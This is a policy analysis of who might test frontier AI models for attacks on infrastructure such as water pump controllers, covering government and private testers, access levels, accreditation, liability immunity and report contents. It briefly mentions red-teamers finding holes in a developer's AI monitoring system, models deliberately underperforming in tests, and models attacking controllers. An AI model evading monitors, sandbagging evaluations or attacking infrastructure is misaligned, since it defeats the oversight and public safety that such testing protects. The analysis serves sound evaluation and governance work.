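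The NSA has cleared staff and long experience of breaking into networks. President Trump's June order told it to work with the Treasury and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge how many models the agency could assess, because the work is secret.

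The Energy Department's national laboratories come closest to combining AI and infrastructure expertise. In a 2007 experiment called Aurora, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its circuit breakers. The department now has two tools, Stormbreaker and Mjölnir, for testing AI systems that utilities might use. The TEST AI Act would direct the department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up a pilot testbed, a shared facility for experiments (Senator Durbin's office, *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing*, 2025). The bill focuses on AI used by federal agencies and on better ways of measuring it, so it would not require developers or water companies to submit anything for testing.

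AISI has the strongest public record of testing frontier models, and its Cooling Tower range includes simulated industrial controls. It also works closely with the NCSC. But it has no regulatory powers and needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. American legislators could recognise its results, but would probably hesitate to let a foreign agency decide what is safe for American power stations.

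### Private testers, regulators and operators

METR is probably the best-known nonprofit evaluator. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

METR's work last autumn gives some idea of its capacity. On October 20 and November 5, it published reviews of two sections of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. On October 22, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. That is a lot for two people in three weeks, but a law covering every large developer would need many such pairs. METR's expertise is also in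 a very different field from plant equipment.

Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes like METR, based at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding. Recruiting would be difficult, since nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, but METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes strong interest from candidates and hires from leading doctoral programmes.

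Commercial evaluators such as Irregular can expand as customers pay for more work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year. CAISI's whole $10 million appropriation would buy 16 to 33 limited audits. For a developer that has spent $10 billion on AI, a $1 million audit would add only 0.01% to that spending. The shortage of qualified people is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than the fees.

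Accounting firms have large staffs and routinely examine confidential records. They could check whether a developer followed its own procedures, which is most of what the Illinois audit requires, but they would need AI specialists to judge whether a hacking test was any good. Demand for auditors is about to jump because of the White House Accord's December 31 deadline. Certification firms such as UL, which test consumer products, could examine a chlorine-dosing product once there was a suitable standard for it.

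Sector regulators, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water, know the industries they supervise but have less experience with frontier models. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported that Obernolte wants CAISI's evaluations to give these regulators a "regulatory toolbox." For example, CAISI could design a test for hidden instructions, and the regulator could decide which plants needed it.

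A large utility's own laboratory could test an AI dosing agent on the controllers the utility uses. The laboratory would be independent of the developer, but its staff might be reluctant to fail a product that their managers had already bought. Small towns would need to share a laboratory.

The ratings below are rough judgements, and individual firms and laboratories vary.

| Candidate | Skill with frontier models | Knowledge of industrial controls | Security clearance | Capacity | Freedom from the AI industry |
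|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong | Limited | Can work with cleared agencies | About $15 million a year | Takes no fees, but needs developers' consent |
| NSA | Strong on hacking | Mainly from the attacker's side | Yes | Secret | High |
| National laboratories | Growing | Strong | Yes | Large, but shared with other work | Fairly high, despite computing partnerships with AI companies |
| UK AISI | Strong | Some | British | More than three times CAISI's staff | Takes no fees, but needs developers' consent |
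| METR | Strong | Little | Unclear | Small | Takes no company money, but relies on companies for access and computing credit |
| Commercial AI evaluators | Strong | Varies | Varies | Can grow with demand | Developers are often the customers |
| Accounting and certification firms | Would need specialists | Some certifiers have it | Varies | Large, but few AI specialists | Developers may be customers |
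| Regulators and operators' laboratories | Limited | Strong | Some staff | Uneven | High, though an operator may want its purchase to succeed |

### Government or private testers?

Gottheimer argues against relying on private testers because he says they lack capacity and security clearances. CAISI also lacks capacity, which may be one reason his bill gives the job to the NSA. His argument about clearances is stronger, because a tester who doesn't know which controllers foreign hackers are targeting could spend a month testing the wrong ones. But the government can clear private staff, as it does for defence contractors, so the need for clearances is a reason to involve the government rather than to exclude everyone else. Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding audits to need both government involvement and some cleared staff.

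Fathom wants the government to license competing private verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so Fathom would let the verifiers keep improving their methods and have the government revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. The FRONTIER Act follows this plan. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists, and they do not want any single institution to have too much power over AI.

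The main difficulty is that this market does not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many licensed IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, and what threatened their independence, so its sponsors evidently do not assume the market will be healthy. Licensing more firms would not create more experts, since CAISI, METR and the new IVOs would all recruit from the same small group. Competition could also favour lenient verifiers if developers choose who reviews them.

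Critics of government testing worry about political control, and CAISI's experience in 2026 supports that concern. In April the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The halt was either incomplete or temporary, because NIST has since listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16.

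A skilled government tester is of limited use if officials can ignore its results. CAISI also had little influence when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. It seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

Supporters of government testing can reply that Congress could fix much of this by replacing the voluntary agreements with a legal duty to cooperate and making CAISI harder to abolish. A president could still choose a compliant leader for it. Private testers would also be exposed to politics, because under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary would appoint the official who issues and revokes their licences.

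Several proposals combine the two approaches. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act came, would have had CAISI license and oversee private verifiers. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants CAISI to lead on mandatory requirements for reviews before release and wants the government to deny contracts to companies that fail. Larger developers would have to undergo these independent reviews, but the reviews would cover cyberattacks and weapons in general rather than infrastructure.

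For infrastructure, dividing the work between the NSA and private testers makes more sense than choosing one of them. The NSA could test for attacks it knows about from classified sources, while private testers examined a company's safeguards and records, which takes longer. Senator Budd's office has asked for a similar arrangement within government, in which CAISI and the NSA would work together and CAISI would publish what it can. A water utility choosing a model could then read CAISI's report, even though it couldn't see classified benchmarks.

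### What different levels of access reveal

Even the best tester can miss a danger, such as a model's ability to take over a pump controller, if the developer provides too little access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

A tester using ordinary queries asks the model to produce an attack. If the model refuses, the tester learns something about its safeguards but very little about its ability. An attacker who got around the refusal might still get a working attack.

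Testers therefore ask the developer for a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse requests, with any filters switched off. This is still black-box access, because the tester sees only inputs and outputs, but it lets the tester see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps the tester distinguish inability from refusal or deliberately poor effort.

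Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internal workings, which might include the probability it assigns to each possible next word. If the model produces one particular dangerous command in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a tester who asks 300 times has about a 74 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). With the probabilities, the tester could calculate how likely that command was without waiting for it to appear, but only if they already knew which command to look for.

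Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples. A tester could fine-tune the model on examples of attacks on industrial controllers to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. This is especially important if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because attackers will then be able to fine-tune it too.

White-box access lets a tester examine and change the model's internal calculations. This can uncover dangerous abilities that never show up in the model's answers, and may reveal internal patterns associated with lying. White-box access also carries the greatest risk of leaks, since a tester might reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by making testers work on site or through a controlled connection, so the weights never leave the developer's computers.

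A tester who can only query the model cannot see how the company behaves. The early warnings of the Hugging Face break-in were in OpenAI's internal alerts and staff decisions, which querying the model would not have revealed. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit that differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

- A limited audit uses black-box access and a small number of internal documents. It can find obvious dangers, but not a gap between what the documents describe and what staff do.
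- A moderate audit adds interviews, internal records and deeper access to the model. The auditor can repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model under review is the one customers use, but would probably miss a secret training run.
- A high-assurance audit gives the auditor continuous access to the whole company for several years. It should catch most concealment.
- A very-high-assurance audit is meant to catch even determined deception, using tamper-evident records and surprise inspections.

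In January 2026, only the limited audit was ready for use. Brundage and colleagues thought the moderate audit could be ready by mid-2026, and the two strictest audits no earlier than 2027.

The time available for testing also affects who can do it. Under the European code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. With three weeks or less, testers usually have to rely on existing tests and cannot repeat the ones that go wrong. Someone who had never tested a pump controller would be unlikely to build a good test in that time.

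### What access the bills guarantee

The FRONTIER Act would guarantee auditors and IVOs much more access than most outside testers get now. Both would be entitled to timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, including unredacted documents. A developer could also give a tester an unreleased model without this legally counting as deployment.

In return, the developer could make an auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking or copying, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Any security rules it imposed on an IVO would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

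The bill does not expressly guarantee the IVO a version of the model without safeguards, access to its weights or a minimum number of days for testing. A developer could argue that the IVO "reasonably" needed only ordinary queries, and the IVO would have to persuade the government otherwise. Federal rules could settle this in advance by listing the access required for each kind of test.

Among other bills, S. 2938 specifically covers access to weights and training data. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA "full access", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

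Some companies have voluntarily offered even closer access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said his company would provide desks, badges and laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment. Embedded evaluators could see how staff respond to an alert as it happens instead of reading about it months later in a report. But companies can withdraw this access unless a law requires it.

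### Combining AI and infrastructure expertise

Most infrastructure tests would need more than one organisation, because even the national laboratories have less experience with frontier models than AISI or METR. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists. The IVO would have to name its planned subcontractors and their qualifications in its licence application. Subcontractors would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole report.

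Suppose an IVO has to judge whether a model could shut down the pumps in a large city. The IVO's staff run the model with its safeguards off. A control-engineering firm sets up controllers like those the city's utility uses, and national laboratory staff with security clearances check whether the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

Engineers and AI specialists can design a flawed test if they don't combine their knowledge. The engineers might connect the controllers as the manual recommends, although many towns leave them open to the internet. The AI specialists might not realise that the recommended setup makes the test too hard. The two groups therefore have to design the test together, long before a model arrives. AISI and SpecterOps worked this way on Zero Energy, which took five months.

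With shared testbeds, IVOs would not each have to build their own collection of pumps and controllers. The draft Great American AI Act would have had the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a testbed programme for public and private laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

An IVO can subcontract for skills it lacks, but its duties would still cover only catastrophic risk, so nobody would have to commission a test of an ordinary dosing agent. A regulator could require one, or a group of small utilities could split the cost of having one engineering firm test the agent on equipment like theirs.

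## How are testers accredited, and how do they lose accreditation?

An outside body accredits a tester after checking that the tester has the staff, methods and impartiality for a particular kind of work. It rechecks periodically and withdraws accreditation if the work gets worse. Laboratories that analyse drinking water have been accredited this way for decades, but American lawmakers are only starting to design a scheme for testers of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal licence, and California has until January 1, 2028, to write its criteria.

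### How accreditation works in other fields

Testing laboratories commonly follow ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard. A laboratory that wants accreditation to measure chlorine in tap water applies to an accreditation body, which sends assessors to watch the staff work, inspect calibration records and check the evidence that the method is accurate. The laboratory must also estimate how far its results could be wrong. In proficiency tests, an organiser sends several laboratories samples without telling them the chlorine content, then compares their results. Accreditation covers only the tests it lists, so a laboratory accredited for chlorine cannot claim accreditation for lead. The accreditation body can suspend or withdraw accreditation for one test or all.

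A laboratory that tests AI could meet many of these requirements, but it would struggle to show that its method works. Chemists can check their methods on a purchased solution with a known amount of chlorine, but AI laboratories can't buy an equivalent, such as a model with a known ability to shut down pumps. Laboratories could run the same model on the same tasks and compare scores, which would at least catch careless work. But ISO/IEC 17025 does not set the tasks or specify what score is dangerous, so an accredited laboratory could correctly run a badly chosen test.

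A different standard applies to firms that certify how a company manages its AI. The company can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, and accreditation bodies can use it to check the firms that issue those certificates. It adds AI requirements to the general standard for such firms. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that it does so because this certification market is new.

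The contents list of ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers, includes conflicts of interest, liability, staff competence, and suspension or withdrawal of certificates. A compulsory annex deals with audit time, which makes it harder for a certifier to win clients by promising a short visit. The certificate covers a developer's management, however, and a well-managed developer can still release a model that is good at breaking into pump controllers. The standard is therefore more useful for yearly audits of a developer's procedures than for evaluations of its models.

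The most useful American comparison is FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud computing services for government agencies. FedRAMP relies on private assessors, who must be accredited by A2LA, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation. Applicants must spend at least a year in A2LA's cybersecurity programme to qualify. A2LA examines their technical competence and their compliance with ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies. FedRAMP then decides whether to accept A2LA's recommendation.

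Assessors must keep doing good work to stay approved. Under rules FedRAMP (2026) adopted for this year, A2LA checks each assessor annually and reassesses it fully at least every two years. Each assessor must also complete at least two assessments every two years, and FedRAMP treats work by unqualified staff as invalid. An assessor with faults has 75 days to correct them. If it takes longer, FedRAMP marks it "in remediation" on its public list and requires a corrective plan. FedRAMP removes an assessor immediately if its accreditation lapses, and never readmits one whose recognition it has revoked twice.

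These assessors check a cloud service against existing security rules. They can establish whether a supplier protects its customers' data, but their approval is not evidence that they could measure what a model might do to a water plant. None of these three schemes is specific to infrastructure or requires anyone to test a frontier model before release.

### Getting a licence under the FRONTIER Act

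The FRONTIER Act would require any organisation to get a licence before acting as an IVO. The U.S. House version sets out the licensing process as follows.

1. The under secretary of commerce for AI security has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. That includes time for public comment, which leaves little time to settle technical disputes.
2. An applicant submits a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's safeguards. The plan must explain how the applicant would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It must also give the qualifications of the staff and any subcontractors.
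3. Expert panels advise the under secretary on granting and revoking licences. Each panel deals with one or more specific catastrophic risks, so a panel on attacks against power grids could include control engineers. The bill leaves the membership to the rules and does not make the advice binding.
4. The under secretary grants a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation.

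No applicant could satisfy the last requirement if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend a fix but cannot make the developer install it. The under secretary would presumably ask whether the plan was good enough to find weak safeguards and identify suitable corrections. The rules must also set minimum requirements for assessments, and the regime's quality would depend heavily on those minimums.

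The bill sets no expiry date for a licence and no schedule of inspections like A2LA's, but it lets the under secretary order another assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. For instance, a second IVO could repeat the first one's test of whether a model can take over a pump controller. If the under secretary used this power regularly, it would provide much of the surveillance the bill otherwise lacks.

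### Losing the licence

The under secretary would have to revoke a licence after making any of these findings:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work, or has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill's verification rules.
- A material change has compromised its independence.
- Models it verified do not have acceptable safeguards.
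- Changes in technology have made its methods obsolete.

An IVO could lose its licence because its methods are obsolete, even if it had kept its promises and missed nothing at the time. This makes sense for AI because last year's hardest test may be easy for this year's models. The licensing rules must also set out which circumstances require corrective action and which require loss of the licence. An IVO with a lesser fault might therefore keep its licence but have to correct the fault, much as FedRAMP's assessors do. General federal law normally gives a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revocation, except in wilful cases or where public safety requires faster action.

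If a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, an IVO can defend itself by showing that it identified the relevant weakness in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure resulted from the developer not making them. The defence fails if the IVO's own assessment or methods were also to blame.

Suppose an IVO reports in January that a model helps users attack pump controllers, and recommends a filter and tighter checks on customers. In June a government tester finds that the model still helps attackers. The IVO keeps its licence if its recommendations would have worked but the developer ignored them. If the developer followed all the recommendations and the attack still succeeds, the IVO cannot use that defence, because its recommendations were inadequate.

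This gives an IVO good reason to report flaws its client would rather not disclose, and to recommend corrections strong enough to work. It may also encourage long reports. An IVO that lists 200 possible weaknesses is more likely to have named the one that later causes trouble, but the developer may not know which to fix first. The licensing rules could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their findings.

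### California's criteria and registry

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system for recognizing independent verification organizations (IVOs), while AB 1405 requires people who conduct a certain kind of audit to register.

Under GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant has competent technical staff, can assess risks and choose suitable methods, manages conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the company it reviews. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

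The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending recognition that take account of faults including misrepresentation, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The FRONTIER Act's revocation list does not specifically mention cybersecurity, which matters because a tester may hold instructions for a working attack on a pump controller or have access to a model without its safeguards.

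Starting on January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit checks whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. An auditor must disclose any certifications it holds, the standards it follows and the basis for its claims about accuracy (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it. A laboratory that only measured a model's hacking ability might not have to register, because it would not be checking compliance with a state law.

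Registered auditors must use skilled staff and follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants are partly exempt. Those who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the law's independence and competence standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountancy rules cover impartiality well but were not written to establish whether someone can test a frontier model.

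### Notified bodies in Europe

The EU's AI Act makes national governments mainly responsible for approving notified bodies, the private assessors that examine some high-risk AI systems. A national authority checks an applicant's competence, independence and resources, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it supplied other evidence. Once approved, the body can assess products for sale throughout the EU.

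The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a testing body's approval. The Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence and intervene if the national government does not act. This protects other countries from a lenient authority, whose approvals would otherwise let poorly tested products into the whole market. The protection currently does little for infrastructure, since suppliers of AI for water and power systems can assess their own products.

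European notified bodies assess products against requirements in the EU AI Act, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Under the FRONTIER Act, applicants would propose many of those details themselves. The European approach makes it easier to compare assessors, but shared standards can become outdated and take time to write, as the delay to the EU's high-risk rules showed.

| Scheme | Who needs approval | Checks after approval | Penalties short of withdrawal |
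|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories whose customers or regulators require it | Periodic assessments | Suspension, or loss of approval for some tests |
| FedRAMP | Assessors whose work FedRAMP accepts | Yearly checks and a full reassessment every two years | Corrective plan and public remediation status |
| FRONTIER Act | Every IVO | No schedule in the bill | Corrective action, with the details left to the licensing rules |
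| California's SB 813 | Nobody; recognition is voluntary | Yearly report by the IVO | Suspension |
| California's AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit from 2029 | Investigations after complaints | Chance to fix the problem |
| EU notified bodies | Assessors for products that need outside review | Monitoring by the national authority | Restriction, suspension and fines |

### Approving testers before there are agreed tests

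The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. A Chamber representative told a legislative committee that a registry without clear standards would produce uneven audits and cause distrust, according to Citizen Portal. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose checks let people trust a company's accounts.

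The comparison with accounting is weaker than it sounds because accountants can consult shared rules about when to count a sale, while AI testers may not agree on which attacks to try or how many successful attacks are too many. The final version of AB 1405 only partly addresses the Chamber's complaint, because it requires auditors to follow standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available."

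Supporters of the IVO model think waiting for agreement would take too long. In Fathom's view, the FRONTIER Act sets one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, instead of writing a test into law, and relies on the threat of revocation to keep competing verifiers' methods good. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of that bill, which helps explain why its scheme is so similar to the FRONTIER Act's.

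Fathom is right that a test written into law would soon be useless. But the bill's standard weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, and two competent IVOs could agree on a model's hacking ability while disagreeing about that balance. The under secretary would also struggle to judge IVOs by whether disasters happen, because an IVO might assess two developers for five years without one. If each developer-year carried the same independent risk, ten developer-years without a disaster would still be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly chance of disaster as high as 26 per cent per developer.

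The under secretary could revoke an IVO's accreditation before anyone is harmed, because the bill makes inadequate safeguards in a verified model a reason for revocation. Government testers could plant a known weakness in a model and see which IVOs found it, much as water laboratories receive samples with a known amount of chlorine. This would be the most direct way to check competence before testers agree on a common method. The bill does not require this check, but the under secretary could probably add it under the bill's broad authority to set rules for IVOs.

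### Competition on leniency

Letting applicants propose their own methods could reward those who propose the least testing. One applicant might plan 300 attempts to make a model attack a simulated pumping station, and another might plan 30. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the first applicant has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successful attack, and the second has about a 74 per cent chance. The second would also be cheaper and quicker, so a developer free to choose its IVO might well prefer it.

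Supporters can point out that the under secretary must approve every part of an IVO's plan and set minimum requirements for all assessments. IVOs would then compete on price, speed and new methods while meeting those requirements. The risk of revocation gives them another reason to do more than the bare minimum, since a developer cannot keep using an IVO that has lost its licence.

Whether this works depends on how high the minimum standard is and who can tell when an IVO falls below it. A requirement to "test for cyber risk" would admit both applicants. A requirement to find a planted weakness of a certain difficulty would probably exclude the one that made only 30 attempts. The under secretary would also have to recruit staff who can judge an unfamiliar method.

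### Too few testers

Strict entry rules reduce the number of bad testers, but they can also deny good ones a licence. Amuse on X's opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares the risk to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The shortage of inspectors could stop projects that no inspector had rejected. The piece acknowledges that only very large developers would need an IVO, so a small start-up would not have to wait for one.

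The FRONTIER Act delays developers' duty to hire an IVO until the government has licensed one with room for a client. But once the government licenses a single IVO with room for one client, every developer already large enough to be covered appears to have a year to hire an IVO. If there were six such developers and no other IVO entered the market, five could not comply and might face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill would work better if each developer's deadline depended on an IVO being available to it.

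A shortage of IVOs would also make revocation harder. If only two served the whole industry and one became careless, revoking its licence would leave its clients without a reviewer and might overload the other. The under secretary could be tempted to let the careless IVO keep its licence. FedRAMP's public remediation status is useful because it lets officials warn customers while the assessor fixes its faults.

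The cost of computing could keep small testers out. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in credits for access to a model, which OpenAI supplied free. A new IVO could hardly compete if it had to pay that much itself, and accepting free credits from a client would raise questions about its independence. A FedRAMP-style year of supervised work would also add to an applicant's costs before it could earn its first fee as a licensed tester.

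The sponsors expected some of these difficulties, and their bill would require yearly reports on the IVO market that cover barriers to entry. California's agency must try to align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept suitable work that a company has already had done to meet another requirement. That could reduce duplicated paperwork, but it would not quickly increase the number of trained people.

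Narrower licences might help more. An engineering firm that knows pump controllers has no obvious way to get a FRONTIER Act licence for that work alone, because an IVO's plan must cover a developer's whole system for managing catastrophic risk. The firm can take part as a subcontractor only if an IVO chooses it. Accreditation bodies avoid this problem under ISO/IEC 17025 by approving laboratories for particular tests. The bill's expert panels already deal with particular risks and could advise on similarly narrow licences.

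### Immunity from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would protect an IVO from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, as long as it held a licence at the time of the assessment. The protection would cover federal and state claims, and would apply even if the IVO carelessly missed a dangerous ability that it should easily have found.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and despite a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. A victim would have to prove all this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher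 standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed its obligations under the bill and the government's regulations and guidance could not be liable.

The procedural rules make such a case even harder. A victim could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any request. Yet those documents might be the only evidence of why the IVO approved the safeguards. Owners of damaged property could not use the exception. If a model caused a blackout that destroyed $2 billion of equipment but injured nobody, and the immunity covered the blackout, the owners could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied.

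Testers have good reason to want this protection. Even a catastrophe that just passed the bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage would bankrupt most testing firms. An IVO with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing $1 billion would face an expected cost of $1 million a year, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate as the starting price of a deep audit. Insurers have little experience to help them estimate the real chance, so they might charge much more or refuse cover. Without some protection, universities, nonprofits and small firms might stay out, which would worsen the shortage of IVOs. Fear of lawsuits could also lead an IVO to fill its reports with warnings instead of giving a clear judgement.

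But immunity removes an important reason to take care. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. It would prevent $1 million of damage on average, five times its cost. An IVO that had to pay for the damage would have reason to do the extra testing, but an immune IVO would mainly be protecting its licence. If losing the licence would cost it $20 million in future income, the same reduction in risk would be worth only $20,000 to it, so it would save money by skipping the extra month.

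The IVO would still have to worry about revocation and damage to its reputation. The immunity does not cover the developer, so a developer that expects victims to sue may want a reviewer who finds problems early. But the immunity would stop the developer from recovering its losses from an IVO that had carelessly missed the danger. The bill's verification provisions set fines only for developers, so a careless IVO would mostly risk losing future business.

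The immunity also has odd boundaries. Because it depends on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, an IVO might be open to an ordinary negligence claim after an attack that injured 40 people but immune after one that injured 60. The immunity probably wouldn't cover an ordinary dosing error that poisoned a town either, because the error falls outside the definition. Subcontractors would have to meet the same obligations as the IVO, but the immunity clause mentions only the IVO, so an engineering firm hired to test pump controllers could be the only reviewer victims could sue.

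Congress could protect IVOs from ruin without removing nearly all their liability by capping damages and requiring insurance up to the cap. A careless IVO would still lose money and might pay higher premiums afterwards. The EU already requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the government takes on the liability or is itself responsible for the assessment. Insurance for frontier-model reviews might be expensive at first, and Congress might have to cover the largest losses. But insurers would have a financial reason to ask how many attacks an IVO had tried before it approved a model's safeguards.

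## How are test results documented, and who sees them?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would get an IVO's full report on a model immediately, and the public would get a redacted copy up to 30 days later. Utilities and hospitals would get only the public copy, even if the report described an attack on equipment like theirs. How much that copy would help them depends on what the IVO must record and what the developer may redact.

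### What a useful report records

Suppose an IVO reports only that it tested a model against pump controllers and found a material weakness. To judge whether the finding matters to its own plant, a water utility would also need the following.

- **The exact version tested.** A model can keep its name while its abilities change, as Claude Mythos Preview did between two rounds of British tests.
- **The configuration.** This means the model's instructions and tools, the time and money it could spend, and whether its safeguards were on. OpenAI's production software cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.
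- **The methods, with the number of attempts.** No successful attacks in 300 runs is much better evidence of safety than none in 12.
- **Any access the developer refused.** Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the tester looked for a danger and found nothing, or never had the chance to look.
- **Failures, including the tester's own.** The UK AI Security Institute disclosed the router mistake that made its Zero Energy network easier to attack, so readers could allow for it.
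- **Fixes.** A reader needs to know what the tester recommended, what the developer did, and whether anyone repeated the test afterwards.
- **The tester's ties.** These include fees, other work for the same developer, and free computing credits.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form for recording details of an audit, so that evaluators are less likely to leave them out. The system cards that developers publish describe the model instead.

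A report should also explain what the tester was hired to do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, some outsiders use their own methods to check a developer's conclusions, while others mainly add expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. For example, an engineering firm that built a simulated pumping station for a developer has not necessarily endorsed the developer's safety claims.

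*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assessment should examine both process and outcomes and recommend concrete improvements. The FRONTIER Act would divide this work between two reports, a yearly audit that mostly covers process and an IVO assessment that covers both process and outcomes. The table compares what the U.S. House bill text requires in each report.

| Information | Yearly audit | IVO assessment |
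|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Not listed | Not listed, though the report must describe its scope and the period covered |
| Methods | Methodology and the kind of information reviewed | Methods and the materials reviewed |
| Limits on access | Not listed | Any material limit |
| Failures | Material departures from the developer's framework, with the reasons | Any failure or material weakness in controlling catastrophic risk |
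| Fixes | Recommendations for better compliance | Corrections needed to reach an acceptable level of mitigation |
| The tester's ties | Conflicts of interest among the audit staff, and how the auditor manages them | A signed statement that the IVO has no conflicts, as federal rules define them |

The biggest gap is the lack of an explicit requirement to state which version and configuration were tested. A careful IVO would include them under "scope", but another might write that it had assessed "the developer's frontier models in the first half of 2028" and argue that this was enough. The under secretary of commerce for AI security could prevent this without an amendment to the bill, by setting the format of both reports by regulation.

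The IVO's conflict-of-interest statement is also less informative than it looks. If the federal definition allowed free computing credits, an IVO could accept $400,000 of them from a developer and truthfully certify that it had no conflict. The licensing rules would make IVOs report their funding to the government, but the bill does not require anyone to publish that information.

### One adverse assessment, day by day

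Suppose the IVO finds that the model can take over a pumping station's controllers and that the developer's safeguards would not stop a determined user. If everyone took all the time allowed, the paperwork would go as follows.

- **Day 0.** The IVO sends its full report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore cannot delay the report or forward a softened version, although the bill does not stop an IVO from showing it a draft first.
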